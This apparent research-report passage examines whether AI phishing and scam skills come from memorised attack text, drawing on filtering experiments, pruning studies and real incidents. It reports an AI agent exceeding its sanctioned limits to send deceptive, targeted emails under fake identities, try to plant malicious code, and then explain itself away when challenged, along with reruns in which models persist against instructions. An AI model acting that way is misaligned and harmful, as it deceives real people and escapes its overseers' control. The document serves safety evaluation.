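Success rates in the simulations depend heavily on the victim. In Yuan and colleagues' dialogues, the scammer succeeded only 4.1 to 5.4% of the time, compared with 73% in the marketplace test. Their victims were ordinary users in a possibly suspicious situation, with no reason to agree. The marketplace buyers wanted the furniture, and their instructions listed what would convince them to pay. Refusals also lowered the success rate in the dialogues. Between a fifth and a third of them broke down, mostly because of the models' safety training.

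Ren and colleagues showed the effect by keeping DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster and changing the model that played the users. The conversation rate was 45.8% against the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, 9.8% against the 72-billion-parameter version, and zero against DeepSeek-V3 itself. The same fraudster could look dangerous or harmless depending on which model played the users, so none of these rates is an estimate of how many people would fall for the scam.

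Simulated victims also make mistakes that people probably would not. In the marketplace test, the model Muse sometimes stepped out of its role as seller to warn the buyer about the scam. In 35 conversations where Muse played the buyer, it considered whether such a warning was an attempt to hijack its instructions, and in at least one it ignored the warning and paid.

The model playing the victim has probably read about the same scams as the model playing the scammer, which further complicates testing for recall. It might answer each stock line as victims do in published accounts, so a memorised scam would go more smoothly than it would with a real person. Or it might recognise a well-known scam and refuse to pay, which would make unfamiliar scams look more effective. Either bias is probably worse when one model plays both roles, as in the marketplace test.

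Simulations are still useful for comparing models because they are cheap (the marketplace test cost about $18 in total) and nobody gets hurt. But every scammer must face the same simulated victim, and the ranking should hold across several kinds of victim. Evaluators could then check part of the ranking with real people, using a harmless request such as installing an app.

### Looking for a memorised plot

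An evaluator can also check for stock replies by taking a model's reply from one finished conversation, putting it at the same stage of another, and asking raters whether it fits. Suppose raters accept 95% of the library assistant's replies in their original conversations. If they also accept 85% of the moved replies, most were general enough to use with anyone. If they accept only 30%, the assistant was responding to the particular member. The evaluator should choose replies to unexpected messages, because a simple acknowledgement fits almost anywhere.

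This method tests single replies, not how the whole conversation unfolds. Testing the whole conversation requires the other person to break the usual order of events. For example, a library member might mention on the second day that the book is already back on the shelf. An assistant working through a memorised sequence would still send the reminder about the fine on the third day. None of the seven studies included a planned interruption like this. A model that changed course would have to be following the conversation, although it could have learned the new course from a different script.

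## Removing attack material from the training data

An evaluator who sees only a model's replies cannot rule out that it learned them from a script nobody has found. A developer can test for this with data filtering, which means removing chosen material from the data before training. The developer trains one model on all the data and another on the same data without the attack text, then compares their phishing emails. This is the most direct causal test because it changes the suspected cause and keeps the task the same. If the second model writes equally well, the skill did not depend on the removed text.

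A model that can write phishing emails after attack material is removed from its training data shows that models can learn this without examples. A model trained on the unfiltered data may still have copied any particular email from examples it didn't need, so the evaluator would still have to search the training data for that email's wording.

### Models that never read about dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text on subjects such as the genetics of dangerous viruses, which is mostly harmless but overlaps with what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and a program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. It flagged 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and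 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The strong filter deleted all of these documents. Under the weak filter, a small model rechecked the flagged documents from the final phase, which reduced deletions in that phase to 4.96% of documents.

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models reached that total by training on a small part of their data twice, so a lower score can't be due to less training.

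The researchers tested the models with four-option questions about the removed subjects. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original test, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and worse than the unfiltered model on the remaining multiple-choice questions. Their general knowledge and reading comprehension showed no clear loss.

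O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method developers use after training to disrupt a model's internal processing of a topic. Circuit breaking suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. But when the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models soon regained the knowledge, while the filtered models still lacked it. A model that fails a test after circuit breaking may therefore still contain the knowledge it seems to have lost, so filtering is the better way to find out what a skill depended on.

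The filtered models lacked the facts but still did well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. This limits what filtering could do about spear phishing, where the important facts concern the target and usually come from the prompt or a web search.

### Whether phishing needs precise knowledge

Filtering works better against some kinds of harm than others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. They expect it to fail for tendencies, such as toxicity or trying to comply with a harmful request, because these don't require precise knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues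 (2025) take a similar view in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, but caution that the evidence is still emerging.

Filtering the training data would probably fail to remove most of what a model needs to write a phishing email. The email needs fluent prose, a plausible reason for writing and a clear request, and a model can learn all of these from ordinary reminders, invoices and invitations. No filter could remove everything that teaches a model to write invitations, and the experts' research invitation in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues differed from a real one mainly in that the project did not exist.

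A model probably learns the more specialised parts of fraud, such as the order of events in a romance-baiting scam or the way a fake invoice leads to a phone call, from a much smaller set of documents. Filtering might remove its knowledge of these plots but leave its writing ability intact. If so, a filtered model would do worse on well-known scams but about as well as before in situations that no published scam fits.

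Filtering could also change how often a model refuses. A model trained on no phishing text might not recognise a request for it, and would then comply more often. An evaluator who scored refusals as failures could conclude that removing the attack text had made the model better at phishing.

### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents would also remove the useful advice that surrounds many phishing samples. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep related knowledge of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those tokens, so the model could not read them either.

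Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold when the researchers deleted documents and more than 7,000-fold when they hid tokens. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Its scores on two medical exams were close to chance, and its written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

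The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, unlike the models in the toxicity studies. This fits the distinction between knowledge and tendencies, though medicine is a much better-defined subject than deception. A classifier can recognise the name of a drug, but a phrase like "please reply by Friday" can appear in both honest and phishing emails.

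Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. To see how firmly each method kept medicine out, they trained the finished models on medical articles until they predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about a billion parameters, this took:

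| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, with unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than document filtering alone. But it is a worse test of recall than filtering, because it damaged the models' medical ability beyond the documents Glarou and Jaggi used for it. A model might therefore fail because of the suppression rather than the missing text. Suppressing phishing knowledge might similarly damage a model's ordinary business writing.

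### Hacking skill after removal

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has reported a with-and-without comparison for a much larger model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test. The model receives a program with a recently disclosed flaw, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

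| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyber material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The version trained with the attack material scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the released version, trained without it, scored 47.7 points higher, or 83% of that gain. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the removed material. The effect of removing it looks larger in the failure rates, because the released version fails 19% of the tasks and the other version fails 9.5%.

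However, both versions were built on a model that had already been trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking probably remained in its weights. The comparison therefore measures only what the later material added. That material included practice tasks as well as text, and a model can gain a general skill from practice without memorising any solution, so the 9.5 points are not an estimate of recall.

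The result bears on fraud only by analogy, because the test involved software flaws and no persuasion. Coding supports hacking much as ordinary writing supports phishing, and if the analogy holds, removing phishing text would leave most of the skill in place. Removal might matter even less for phishing than for hacking, because phishing mostly doesn't require the exact technical detail needed to take over a program. But it might matter more, because Moonshot's model could run its attempts and see whether they worked, while a model writing an email gets no such feedback and might rely more on examples.

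### What a missed remnant would do

If the filter misses some attack text, a good score no longer shows that the model succeeded without relying on it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can hardly be sure of removing everything from data sets this large.

A model can learn a surprising amount from the little text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, some of which contained short French phrases. A filter for French pages would have missed those phrases, just as a filter for phishing emails might miss a sample email in the middle of a bank's advice page.

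*DETER* also suggests how little text is needed. The billion-parameter models trained on about 20 billion tokens, and 0.10 million tokens of medical text, or about one token in 200,000, were enough to undo the effect of document filtering. A remnant scattered through the training data would probably have less effect than the same text at the end of training, and some of the recovery may have come from the model getting used to the style of medical articles. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted far more training, up to 305 million tokens on the removed subject, but they were tested on facts. Perhaps a model regains a familiar style faster than precise facts. If so, a small remnant would be more of a problem for phishing, where style matters a lot.

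Imperfect filtering is a bigger problem for text that appears many times. If a well-known scam appears in 50,000 slightly different copies and the filter catches 99% of them, 500 remain. The models in RAVEN reproduced the boat-race passage after training on far fewer than 500 copies, although their training data was much smaller.

Filtering can also remove too much text, as O'Brien and colleagues did deliberately. An equally strict phishing filter might delete genuine bank notices and password resets, and the model would then write worse phishing emails because it had read too little ordinary business email.

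### One mechanism for several kinds of harm

Researchers can also remove part of a finished model instead of part of its data. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that models use to produce harmful answers. They gave each weight W a score based on the loss L, which is high when the model finds a harmful answer improbable:

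score = W × (rate at which L changes as W increases)

A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make the harmful answer less probable. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This changed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful output fell sharply, even when the model could not refuse, and the model kept most of its general abilities.

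Removing the weights identified using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. This is evidence against the idea that the model keeps a separate collection of memorised answers for each kind of harm, with its own route to the output, because removing one collection should then have left the others intact.

The pruning result doesn't count against item-by-item recall in general. The shared weights might be a common step through which the model delivers harmful answers, whether it remembers or composes them. Removing that step would block all of these answers, even if the model stored each remembered one separately. Two further results support this reading. The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, and a little training on harmful examples largely restored their answers, so the knowledge was still there. The separation was also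 much clearer in models with safety training than in those without it, which suggests that the shared step comes partly from learning what to refuse.

Fraud was not among the five kinds of harm that Orgad and colleagues tested. The pruned models refused harmless questions about financial advice more often, so the mechanism may extend to financial topics, but this is only weak evidence that phishing depends on it.

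### An experiment for phishing text

None of these studies removed phishing text alone. A team could do so with an openly published training set. It would train several models from scratch, with the same size, number of tokens and post-training:

- One model reads the full data.
- One reads the data without phishing samples, but with the advice around them.
- One reads the data without an equal amount of ordinary email, which shows the effect of losing any text of that kind.

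The team would need to remove phishing material from the post-training data too, and switch off web search. The team should also train each model several times, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

To estimate how much attack text remains after filtering, the team could first hide 1,000 invented samples in the data, on the same kinds of pages as real ones. If the filter missed 20 of them, it probably missed about 2% of the real samples too. The team could then repeat the experiment with stricter filters. If the phishing scores stayed level while the estimated share missed fell from 2% to 0.2%, leftover attack text would be a less likely explanation for the scores.

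Each model would write messages for well-known pretexts, for situations that no known scam fits, and for ordinary business purposes. Raters would score the messages out of 100 without knowing which model wrote them, and the team would count refusals separately. The results might look like this:

| Training data | Well-known pretexts | New situations | Ordinary email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80 | 65 | 82 |
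| No phishing samples | 62 | 63 | 81 |
| Less ordinary email | 79 | 65 | 81 |

In this invented example, removing phishing emails from the training data lowers the score on well-known pretexts by 17 points more than removing the same amount of ordinary email (79 − 62), but by only 2 points more in new situations (65 − 63). The model would have relied on the phishing emails mainly for pretexts that attackers already use.

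If the scores in both columns had fallen by 17 points, recall would be a poor explanation, because the samples would have taught the model something it could use in situations they did not cover. A fall in score shows that the model needed the samples. Only comparing the falls in familiar and new situations indicates whether it was repeating the samples or had learned from them.

The team could also describe a well-known pretext in the filtered model's prompt. If the model then wrote as well as the unfiltered one, it had lacked knowledge of the pretext rather than writing ability.

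Model size is the main practical difficulty. A small model may write poor emails even if it was trained on attack material, which would hide any effect of removing that material. Training large models several times is expensive. Starting each version from an existing model would be cheaper, but that model would already have been trained on the phishing text.

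## Reports from government tests, developers and real campaigns

Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence closest to real harm comes from incidents, criminal campaigns and developers' own tests. Incident investigators mostly want to know what happened and how to prevent it, so they seldom collect what an evaluator would need to tell whether a model recalled the attack text or composed it.

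### Emails that nobody asked for

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could find protected data in a simulated computer network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and sent them targeted emails under invented names. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

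AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the incident doesn't show how often released products would behave this way. In some runs, an error in the task prompt also made the challenge look unsolvable by legitimate means. The error is only part of the explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

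Here the agent chose both the targets and the method, whereas in the experiments on tailoring, researchers chose the targets and asked for a persuasive message. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's technical report on his blog, writes that the agent searched for keywords related to the test and found a project that it apparently believed, wrongly, was part of the test. Its choice of target was therefore a mistake, and a keyword search takes little skill.

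The agent also adjusted after a real person interrupted it by warning publicly that the code was malicious. None of the seven studies of scam conversations included a planned interruption. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent then altered its earlier work, gave an innocent explanation and arranged additional apparent support. A fixed script that ignored the warning would not have responded this way. However, denying an accusation is an obvious move, and a model could have learned it from accounts of other scams.

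### What the missing text would show

AISI's summary doesn't reproduce the emails or mention any comparison with known phishing. Without the text, an outsider can't tell whether the facts about each maintainer changed the story or only filled slots in a template. A reader commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* says that one agent signed off in Danish to a Danish-speaking maintainer. If that is true, the agent used a fact about its target, but a sign-off is one of the easiest parts of a message to swap.

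Schneier points out that the technical report includes the exact prompt, so others can check how much of the plan came from the testers. He also quotes an instruction to try different methods if the first one fails. The agent's persistence may therefore come partly from its instructions, although AISI never told it to deceive anyone.

A recall check would also have to cover what the agents read during the test. One agent left messages and reusable material online, and later agents found and used them. A later agent could therefore have copied its approach from an earlier one rather than remembering it from training or working it out. For the same reason, the 19 actions are not independent examples, and most came from one sustained effort by one agent. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

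### Reruns of the incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) later tested whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, they put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident. Claude Opus 5, one of the eight, simulated the outside world in every run, so no real person received anything. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

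| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
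| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These rates measure propensity, so they don't rank the models by skill at deception. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack more often if the task were easier. The newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested, which may have lowered their rates. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so its 32% rate is also hard to interpret.

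In another experiment, the researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 such edits. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

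Memorisation is a doubtful explanation for why Mythos 5 carried on regardless of new facts, because when asked directly it often answered correctly that continuing would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also lists such "motivated reasoning" among the causes of the incident. Ignoring a new fact in a perturbation test can look like following a memorised script, so an evaluator who sees this should ask the model about that fact before blaming memory.

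The reruns did not test whether the messages resembled known attacks. A different kind of rerun could help with that. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuild reported incidents offline, together with a matched control that lacks only the cause the report blames. They then compare how often harm occurs:

effect of the cause = share of runs with harm when it is present − share of runs with harm when it is absent

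In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's database, according to the report because a test program used the same database as the live website. Current models deleted the data in about half of the rebuilt sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions, where the test program had its own temporary database. Across all 108 replications, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. The original reports were often unreliable. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records, and 2 conflicted with their own sources.

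This control can't isolate recall, because memorised text is in the model's weights, not in the rebuilt environment. Removing the memorised text would mean training another model on filtered data. But an evaluator could rebuild the UK incident many times with invented projects and maintainers, and check whether the emails differ in more than names and project details.

### A phishing service with no two messages alike

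EvilTokens is a service that criminals rent to break into Microsoft 365 accounts. *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, from the security company Huntress, reports that no two phishing messages were identical across 344 victim organisations in one wave of attacks. Huntress attributes the variation to AI.

Other investigators disagree about what the AI did. Microsoft reports that attackers used generative AI to write emails that suited each victim's role. In *EvilTokens*, published by the rival security company Abnormal AI, Devendorf (2026) states that AI is "not being used to write phishing emails" and that the service instead uses it to summarise and translate mail in accounts that criminals have already entered. Both could be right, because Devendorf examined the service, while Microsoft described a wider campaign whose attackers may have written their emails with other tools.

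Cisco Talos and WeLiveSecurity, both run by security companies, also mention personalised messages, but they cite Microsoft for this, so their reports add less support than separate findings would.

Even if AI did write every message, unique wording would be weak evidence of new skill. A mail merge can make almost every library reminder different by filling in the member's name, the book's title and the due date. The template's wording can vary too. If a reminder has five sentences and the library writes four versions of each, it has 4^5 = 1,024 different reminders, enough to send each of 344 members a different one. A language model's wording also varies by chance, so it could produce 344 versions of the same memorised story.

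Like distinct-n, uniqueness measures only how much the messages differ from each other, not how far they are from known attacks. The pretexts in this campaign were familiar. Microsoft lists invoices and requests for proposals among the themes, and WeLiveSecurity adds shared documents and calendar invitations, often with short stock phrases. This fits template reuse at least as well as it fits composition. Investigators could learn more by removing names and company details from the messages and comparing the rest with phishing from before the service existed.

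The campaign's success doesn't settle the question either. Microsoft reports that it succeeded more often than earlier attacks of this type, but attributes the increase to automation and a technical change in the sign-in step, not to better writing. The use Devendorf describes could still help attackers considerably. Summarising a stolen mailbox saves hours of reading, and translation lets criminals work in languages they don't know, but neither requires the model to compose a deceptive message.

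Huntress' best-known figure, a 1,380% increase, changed as others repeated it.

| Source | What increased | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Huntress | All phishing of the type EvilTokens uses | July to December 2025 and January to April 2026 |
| Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* | The EvilTokens group's AI-enabled attacks | "In 2026", in the headline |
| CyberScoop | EvilTokens' phishing attacks | Early 2026 and the same period in 2025 |

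An increase of 1,380% means 14.8 times as many attacks, but Huntress' summary doesn't give the starting number. The increase could be from 10 to 148 or from 10,000 to 148,000. The later period was also shorter, so if Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose by a factor of 14.8 × 6 ÷ 4, or about 22. The data come from organisations that Huntress protects, so growth in its customer base could explain some of the increase. Huntress also sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise their growth. A count of attacks also doesn't show who or what wrote the messages.

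### What developers test before release

Developers can check for recall more easily because they have their models' training data. They report their safety tests in documents called model cards or system cards, but two from 2026 contain little about phishing.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation with a single test, a word game called MakeMeSay. The model has 15 turns to get another model to say a codeword without using the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI concludes that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it did badly on a particularly simple test.

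The game doesn't fully support that conclusion. Steering a conversation towards a codeword is a very different task from writing a believable invoice, and a model could be bad at the first and good at the second, especially if it had memorised many phishing emails and few word games. The opponent was also a small model, and simulated victims are a poor guide to how people respond. xAI also reports results on AgentHarm, which includes fraud tasks. Grok 4.20 went along with 30% of the harmful requests in that test, but xAI uses it to measure refusals, so the result is better evidence of how often the model complies than of how well it carries out fraud.

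OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its contents list has no section on persuasion, phishing or social engineering. The card does report that GPT-5.6 Sol avoided forbidden output 98.7% of the time in a test of "nonviolent illicit behavior", which may cover fraud, but this test also measures the model's willingness to help rather than its capability. OpenAI has since released newer models, including the GPT-6 Astra in AISI's reruns.

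*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's critical capability level for harmful manipulation. At a critical capability level, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with the model, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. One good phishing email would therefore not be enough, but a model that could run long scams on very many people might qualify. In April 2026, DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to detect less extreme risks earlier.

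The threshold depends on a model's effect on people, which the company's manipulation experiments measured directly. A model could reach it with memorised scripts if they worked. But the definition refers to additional harm, which, like uplift, depends on what criminals can already do with the same scripts.

xAI's card and DeepMind's announcement don't mention a check for memorised attack text, and OpenAI's contents list has no section on one. A developer that tests phishing could search its own training data for the resulting emails and publish the length of the longest matches next to the score. For a company with a searchable index of its data, this would take seconds per email.
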